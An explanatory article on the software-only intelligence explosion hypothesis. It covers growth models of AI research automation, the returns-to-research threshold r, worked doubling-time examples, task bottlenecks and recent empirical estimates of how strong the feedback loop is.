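# The software-only intelligence explosion hypothesis

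## What the hypothesis says

The software-only intelligence explosion hypothesis holds that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do AI research, they could improve the algorithms, training methods and data behind AI fast enough that each advance brings the next one sooner, even if AI companies never added another computer chip. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set the idea out at length in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They do not expect the supply of chips to stay fixed, but assume it does in order to isolate this feedback loop. Any growth in hardware would add to the progress from software.

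The hypothesis is a conditional claim about how fast AI would progress once AI systems had taken over the work of AI researchers. Someone could accept it and still doubt that AI systems will ever take over that work.

### Once round the loop

If a company trained a model that could do AI research as well as the company's own staff, it could then run many copies of the model on the same chips, because training a model takes far more computing power, or "compute", than running one copy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. That figure assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much compute to run as today's models, but the first ones might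 need far more. Forethought calculates that if a system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

The company has the copies read earlier results, propose changes, write code and run experiments. Eventually one of them finds a way to get the same output from half the computation. Once the company has built that discovery into its models, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which start looking for the next improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

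A toy model from Forethought shows that this kind of loop can either fizzle out or explode. Each AI researcher in the model writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the researchers' efficiency. A single researcher writes them in two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after takes eighteen, the resulting four need four and a half, so progress fizzles out. If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, the two researchers need only a month and a half. If the number of papers required then keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows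 faster than the difficulty. Growth models express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort, or r, and growth is explosive when r is above 1.

An intelligence explosion therefore requires the doubling time of AI software efficiency to keep getting shorter, not just to drop once. Forethought put that doubling time at roughly six months in early 2025 and guessed that a huge automated workforce might cut it to a month or two. If it then stayed at a month or two, progress would be very fast but steady.

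### Why software could move faster than hardware

AI developers can make better systems by using more computing power, which comes from spending more money or from better chips. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was essentially a larger version of GPT-2. Developers can also improve the software, which in this debate means nearly everything except the chips: the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the data, the settings of a training run, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts that lets a finished model browse the web or split a job among several copies of itself.

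AI could also speed up work on hardware, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But a better chip design has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that typically take years, whereas a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately once it is finished, as Chan and colleagues point out. Ideas that require a new model take longer to put into use, because the largest training runs can take three months or more. Better scaffolding, or more efficient code for running an existing model, can reach every copy at once.

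This loop also differs from older ones in how much of the work it speeds up. A faster chip helps its designers with some of their tasks, but people still have to do the rest. As AI systems take over more of AI research, each software advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one.

### What the chips are used for

A company's chips have three uses that matter to the loop. Training compute is used to produce a model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, often by training smaller, unreleased models. Inference compute is used to run trained models, including any that work as researchers. The hypothesis fixes the total number of chips but lets the company move them between these uses, so chips running AI researchers are unavailable for those researchers' experiments.

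Outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. They found no data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers, which would show whether the loop's workforce is growing.

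Training begins with pretraining, a long run in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. In post-training, developers then tune the model to follow instructions, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for succeeding at practice tasks. Post-training used to take much less compute than pretraining, but according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Tim Genewein, Matija Franklin and colleagues, the later stages have begun to match and overtake it. An improvement confined to post-training can start from an existing pretrained model, which shortens the improvement cycle.

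Software progress can also take two forms. Efficiency is the useful work a system does per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the range of tasks it can do at all. Compared with GPT-3.5, the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a gain in efficiency, while GPT-4 was mostly a gain in capability. The boundary is blurred, because a developer who finds a more efficient way to train a model can use the saved compute to train a larger, more capable one. Forethought judges capability gains to be more important in practice and much harder to measure. It is unclear, for example, how many doublings of efficiency would be as valuable as ChatGPT's improvement in conversation over the model underneath it.

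The hypothesis concerns growth in intelligence, but most recent models of it track efficiency, since doubling efficiency on fixed chips doubles the number of AI workers. Ord objects that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He still regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers would presumably also pursue capability whenever that was more effective.

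### From Good's machine to the software-only version

The general idea dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

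The philosopher David Chalmers later identified a premise that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", recast the problem as one about growth rates, asking how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds.

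Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 also put the process into equations, but Ord notes that in their models AI labour sped up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Sceptics objected that chips still have to be manufactured, however clever their designers are. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson examined whether the loop could run without improvements in hardware. They called the result a "software intelligence explosion". Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described the same loop that year as a "software-only singularity".

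By September 2026, prominent AI researchers were taking the hypothesis seriously. Chan and colleagues, a group of twenty-two that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, conclude that there is a coherent path to a software-driven explosion which fits the existing evidence. They also conclude that the gains from automating research have not yet reached the level that would set one off. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that the group also includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper is limited as independent confirmation of the hypothesis, since Eth and Davidson are both authors and several of the others work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

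### Rival terms

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed the literature from Good onwards and found that most of its terms had been used only by the people who coined them. The few terms that caught on cause more trouble, because writers use them for quite different events.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) especially inconsistently. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, report that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from AI systems into AI development, while Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Jack Clark, one of its two authors, wrote in his newsletter the same month and distinguished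 a "maximalist" version of RSI, which matches this definition, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely see their productivity compound. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

Because these definitions differ, Ord and Scribner reach opposite conclusions about whether RSI has begun, though neither is wrong about the state of AI. Ord's definition is broad enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon run out, so under it RSI began years ago. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines RSI as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and reports that it has not arrived.

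The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is also misleading. In a sceptical commentary, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self is supposed to be. The software-only hypothesis does not require one, because no system has to rewrite its own code. It is enough that one generation of models helps a company build the next.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" as their technical term instead of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). It means that AI systems are sufficient to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. They distinguish this from the automation of research, because progress could slow down even if AI systems matched human researchers at every task, at equal cost. Acceleration also may not last, because the strength of the feedback can change as systems improve.

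"Intelligence explosion" has a strict and a loose sense. Cunningham and colleagues use it strictly, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it loosely, to mean that years of advances happen in months or less, which is possible without capabilities going to infinity. "Singularity" has an even wider range of meanings. The writer Vernor Vinge used it in 1993 for the point at which old models of the world stop working, and the economist William Nordhaus used it for economic growth above 20% a year. Ord uses it only for a feature of an equation, a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to follow the curve all the way up. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without having such a date.

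The table gives the senses that apply from here on. "Recursive self-improvement" appears only where someone else uses it.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Software progress | Improvement in algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model, as opposed to more or better chips |
| Full automation of AI research | The point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research and development at least as well and as cheaply as people |
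| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour or compute |
| Software-only intelligence explosion | A sustained, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress, driven by better software alone on a fixed stock of chips |
| Singularity | A prediction, within a mathematical model, of infinite growth by a definite date |

### What could stop the loop

Given these distinctions, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design better machines may still take longer to design each successive one. Most of the disagreement is about four obstacles. Ideas may get harder to find, so that keeping up the same pace requires an ever larger workforce. AI systems may be unable to do some part of the research, which would hold back the rest. Compute for experiments or data for training may run short, leaving millions of automated researchers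 with too little to work with. Finally, training a new model takes time, which limits how quickly one generation can replace another, however good the ideas are.

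## The growth model when AI does all the research

Economists already had a model for the first of these obstacles, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and most mathematical work on the software-only hypothesis adapts it. The model comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Applied to AI software, the central equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers. Full versions of the equation also include a constant for the researchers' productivity, which changes the speed of progress but not the shape of its curve.

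The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, measures how much faster research goes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41%, because some researchers repeat each other's work.

The exponent β, the idea-difficulty parameter, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). The percentage growth rate is A^(−β) × E^λ, so if β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage improvement per month each time the software doubles in quality.

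A fixed human workforce therefore produces slowing growth whenever β is above zero. With β at 1, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Steady growth requires a growing workforce, which is why Jones concluded that an economy's long-run growth rate depends on population growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With those values, the number of researchers must grow by 4% a year for technology to keep improving by 1.25% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives about 0.31, which is λ/β, or r.

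### Replacing the researchers with software

Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Substituting kA for E gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of c × A^(λ−β). Better software raises this rate through λ, because there are more researchers, and lowers it through β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the same threshold, and Chan and colleagues use it in their supplement.

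- **r below 1:** Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- **r exactly 1:** Every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. This would normally be an unlikely coincidence, but Forethought suggests that people might hold progress near this point by putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns.
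- **r above 1:** Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

Forethought's toy model fits this scheme. It has no duplication, so λ is 1. The version that fizzles out has a β of about 1.58 and an r of 0.63, and the version that explodes has a β of about 0.58 and an r of 1.71.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if λ were 1.40 and β were 1.01. These values are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

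Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. The next takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. After roughly eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and improvements that now take a year would need only about five weeks. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total and would make the software about 500 times as good as at the start.

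Raising β to 2.00 and leaving everything else unchanged lowers r to 0.70. Each doubling then takes about 52% longer than the last, and five doublings take just over five years. By then, software quality is growing at an eighth of its original rate. The table shows both cases and the dividing line between them.

| Months needed for each doubling | r = 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | r = 1 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.40) | r = 0.70 (λ = 1.40, β = 2.00) |
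|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All five | 14.0 | 22.5 | 61.1 |

The 17-month figure depends heavily on two inputs, one of which is the length of the first doubling. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones. If that jump cut the first doubling to one month, progress would reach ten times its new starting pace in less than four months. Even a fizzle could then be fast for a while. In a case Forethought works through, with a first doubling of one month, an r of 0.7 and no duplication, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down.

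The other input is λ. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict it to 1 or less, because they use it to represent duplicated effort. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers made progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other much more than they got in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up would then take about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the timetable also depends on λ.

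### Different quantities called r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities, often with the same threshold of 1. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A after the substitution, 1 + λ − β. In the worked example, this exponent and λ/β are both 1.39, because β is 1.01 and the two quantities are equal when β is 1. They can be far apart for other values of β. With the values for the whole economy given above, λ/β is 0.31 but Ord's exponent is −0.65. The two always fall on the same side of 1, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but one cannot replace the other in a formula.

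Even papers that define r as λ/β may measure research effort differently. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, whose work popularised the ratio, measured effort as research spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues count only labour because they want to know what would happen if the stock of chips stayed the same, and they point out that this gives a lower r than counting every input.

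### Whether twice the efficiency means twice the researchers

The derivation relies on E = kA. This equation follows almost directly if software improvements reduce the compute needed to run a model. If developers instead find more efficient ways to train models, the same chips produce a more capable model rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues keep the equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

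This is a practical problem because existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Epoch AI raises the same problem with its own data. Its computer vision figures measure training efficiency, and its reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Neither is quite the kind of efficiency the model requires.

If r is above 1, progress can accelerate even when research effort rises somewhat less than proportionally with software quality. Suppose that E = kA^m, where E is research effort, A is software quality, and m is 1 if the two are proportional and less than 1 if some of the gain is lost. Progress then accelerates only if m is greater than 1/r. In the worked example, 1/r is 0.72, so each doubling of software quality would have to increase effective research labour by more than about 65%. With an r of 1.1, the increase would have to be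 more than about 88%.

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Because E is a single number, enough weak researchers can make up for any strong one. The model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. Chan and colleagues accept that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

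The objection is weaker early in the process than later. Under full automation, the company would be copying its best researchers rather than first-year students. But those copies might eventually reach problems that no number of them could solve, and further progress would then require more capable systems.

Chan and colleagues point out that the importance of quality could also make the loop stronger. If one excellent researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, a gain in capability adds more to research effort than the proportional assumption allows, and the true r is higher than estimated. Both arguments can be right, since the loop would be weaker than the model implies if it only produced more copies, but could be stronger if it also produced better researchers. Tadepalli's own model, which divides research into separate tasks, requires sufficiently fast progress in both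 efficiency and capability.

### Whether more researchers always help

The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. When λ is below 1, extra researchers help less than proportionally, but a large enough number of them can still produce any speed of progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

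Trammell therefore adds a ceiling, set by the tools available for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together on one project, are an example of such a tool. Better tools raise the ceiling, and what happens next depends on how quickly they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
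- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r below 1 still rules out an explosion in this version, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes another way λ might fall. AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to split up, so more and more of the remaining work would require waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Eventually additional researchers would have almost nothing useful to do.

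AI researchers have some advantages over people here. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. This could produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually be able to train AI systems to think more differently from one another than people do.

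Researchers have barely studied how high the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The standard model's record helps little, because economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

### What the infinity means

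If r stays above 1, software quality in the equation becomes infinite by a definite date. In the worked example, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Because the intervals keep shrinking at this rate, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, about 19 months. Progress reaches ten times its initial speed in month 17, and the infinitely many remaining doublings would all have to happen in the following two months.

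No real process could do this, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips can run only so fast. Ord treats the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date, which is how physicists often treat singularities. The curve could still describe the earlier part of the process well, just as exponential growth is a good model of many things that eventually level off. Accelerating growth might fit AI progress for only a short time, but over a very large range of software quality. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches its physical limits.

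It could fall much sooner, because λ and β need not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each use half of a system's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the system would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up at first, then stall until AI could improve the other process too. The same thing happens when a technique is already near its limit. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can at most double its efficiency.

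Whether A reaches infinity also depends partly on the form of the equation. When growth depends on a fixed power of A, any growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord gives dA/dt = A log(A) as an alternative in which the growth rate keeps rising but A remains finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the total grew, perhaps by learning from the others' work. Ord admits that the range of such equations is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate work or ideas become harder to find. He argues separately that infinite growth is impossible if each cycle of the loop takes at least some minimum time.

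Some quantities, however, can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, that average becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%. The time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system could do the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly at any length, but it might still be worse than people at skills the test leaves out, such as learning from a few examples.

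## When some research tasks still need people

The growth model treats AI research as a single kind of work that AI systems take over completely. Real research involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, coding it, running it, interpreting the results and deciding which ideas to try in a full-scale training run. AI systems are unlikely to master all of these stages at once. An AI system might write excellent code for years before a company trusts it to decide what goes into the next flagship model.

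Suppose a research project takes a team ten weeks, five of which are spent writing and debugging code. If an AI system did the coding instantly, each project would take five weeks, so the team could finish twice as many in the same time. Further improvements to the AI's coding would save no more time. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do nine of the ten weeks' work instantly.

### Why the remaining tasks set a ceiling

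In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied this reasoning to whole economies, using William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that are hard to improve take up more of it. Growth then comes to depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues concluded that the same effect could prevent explosive growth if AI automated most but not all of the work of producing ideas.

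In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, who also devised the 1995 growth model, calls the steps that resist automation "weak links". Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that economic growth will not accelerate until automation has removed the vast majority of these links.

The height of the ceiling depends on how well plentiful work can substitute for scarce work. A team with plentiful coding labour might test fifty designs instead of debating which two are most promising, and so need less human judgement for each discovery. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, as in the ten-week project. Between 0 and 1, plentiful work can partly make up for scarce work, and at 1 or above there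 is no ceiling.

Tadepalli derives a formula for the ceiling. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and suppose there is unlimited AI labour for those tasks. The output of a fixed group of human researchers can then rise by at most a factor of:

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, the ceiling is 2 when AI can do half the tasks and 10 when it can do 90% of them. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 5.9 at half and about 366 at 90%. At that value, it rises by a factor of about 5.9 each time the human share halves.

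Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and he treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Across those values, the ceiling at 90% automation ranges from 10 to more than 760,000. So if a company announced that AI could do 90% of its research tasks, outsiders would know very little about how much faster its research could go.

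### Two conditions instead of one

A high ceiling is useful only if there is enough AI labour to get near it. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency gains, which add AI labour, from capability gains, which raise the ceiling. Unusually, he counts it as an efficiency gain when a model that can already write code starts writing better code at the same cost.

The table shows the research output his formula gives when σ is 0.61, as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

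| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

If efficiency improves but capability does not, a company moves down a column. With half the tasks automated, going from 10 to 100 times as much AI labour raises output by little more than a quarter, because the human tasks already limit output.

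If capability improves but efficiency does not, the company moves along a row. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, automating 90% of the tasks raises output to about 11. Further automation cannot raise it more, because 11 is the total supply of human and AI labour, and the company is spreading the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without efficiency gains, progress slows as it would with a fixed human workforce.

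Both improvements therefore have to outrun the growing difficulty of ideas. Let η be the percentage by which AI labour rises when software quality improves by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the share of tasks only people can do falls. With λ and β as in the standard growth model, an explosion requires both of these:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

The efficiency condition is the familiar threshold, except that η allows for software gains that do not turn one for one into AI labour. If η is 1, the condition is r > 1. The capability condition applies the same test to the ceiling, which rises by μ/(1−σ) percent for each 1% improvement in software. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a rate of return. Both returns must be above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates.

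In this model, each doubling of software quality reduces the human share of research by the same proportion, so the share approaches zero but never reaches it. Progress can still explode, depending on how quickly the share shrinks. Forethought's analysis instead starts from the point where AI has fully automated research.

### How close recent trends come

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth by pooling four measurements, with half the weight on the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance on graduate-level science questions. The pooled estimate is about a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates gives an efficiency return of 1.07, which means that each time research effort doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient. It has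 to become at least twice as efficient to sustain the next doubling.

Capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. He then uses 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing to estimate how much research work falls into tasks of each length. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to extra training compute. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

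Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is so close to 1 that a return about 6% lower would rule out an explosion in the model. To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges covering the published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%, but both held in only 49%. Efficiency gave the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

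He warns that 49% is the share of draws that produced an intelligence explosion, using ranges he chose, and not the probability of one. The data are too noisy, and too focused on past AI development, to support a precise probability. Most of the spread comes from the rate of efficiency progress, on which his sources differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

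The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli fitted his curve to tasks of more than four hours, but only 15 of the 96 tasks were that long, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Two other data sets, on open-source programming and on professional work in 44 occupations, give similar or higher figures, though neither covers AI research. But fitting the curve to tasks of one hour or more would cut the capability return to about 1.4, and if σ were also 0, the return would be about 0.5.

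A more basic problem is the assumption that the longest tasks are the hardest to automate. Choosing a research question might take an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a month of programming. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which decisions about research direction lack. If AI kept struggling with short judgement calls, the share of tasks left to people could stop falling even as the time horizon kept growing, and capability would be the bottleneck after all.

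The model could also be too pessimistic. If an AI system chose research directions far better than any person, it would count only as a more efficient worker at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could make the model too optimistic.

### How strong the loop is now

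Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop without listing tasks at all. They break it into three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises, in the long run, when research effort increases
- how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient

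Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If the product is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. A bottleneck lowers one of the elasticities. For example, if people still have to interpret every experiment, each improvement in the models adds less to research effort than the one before.

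Cunningham and colleagues set the elasticity of algorithmic efficiency to research effort at 1, because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines models' results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. It is still unknown how much each point raises research productivity, but the loop sustains itself if the increase is more than about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency.

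They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude has made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by just under half, so each round of the feedback loop would yield less than the one before. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

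The true average was probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. Labour is also only one input to research, so making staff four times as productive would increase total research effort less than fourfold. The calculation also combines a survey from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview with a different model's score.

But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, which an average over the whole period may not show. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was useful to researchers. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. They take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research.

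The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% estimate. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training and everything else are included. If Ho's estimate were right and the other values stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 7%, so 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

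Company accounts can also be used to estimate the missing figure. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the response of research effort to capability should equal the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how well one more capable model replaces several copies of a weaker one. Cunningham and colleagues derive values of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 for that number. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers before the loop sustained itself. At 0.15, even spending the entire budget would fall just short. The threshold therefore looks high, but the estimates behind the number are old and come from two separate studies, and no company has published the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI researchers.

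### How fast automation would have to advance

A model that includes the rest of the economy can produce a much lower threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI software helps engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips in turn help AI researchers. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

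*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about this work by the same four authors, reports that explosive growth requires AI to take over only 13% of tasks, if it takes over the same share in every sector. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would double. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have historically diminished much less in hardware. An economy just above the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to reach the singularity in the equations. But in one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks everywhere else leads to a singularity within six years.

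These figures are for an economy that can build more chips and improve their design. The software-only hypothesis rules out both by assumption, so none of the figures is an estimate for it. The figures were also calculated with σ set to 1, which means the tasks left to people impose no ceiling. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major simplification, and they believe bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI.

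If σ is below 1, AI workers add less and less to output as they become more plentiful. The column calls this "endogenous dampening" and credits the point to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which argues that weak links restrain explosive growth. In the paper's preliminary analysis of key sectors of the US economy, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, while the tasks left to people still improve slowly.

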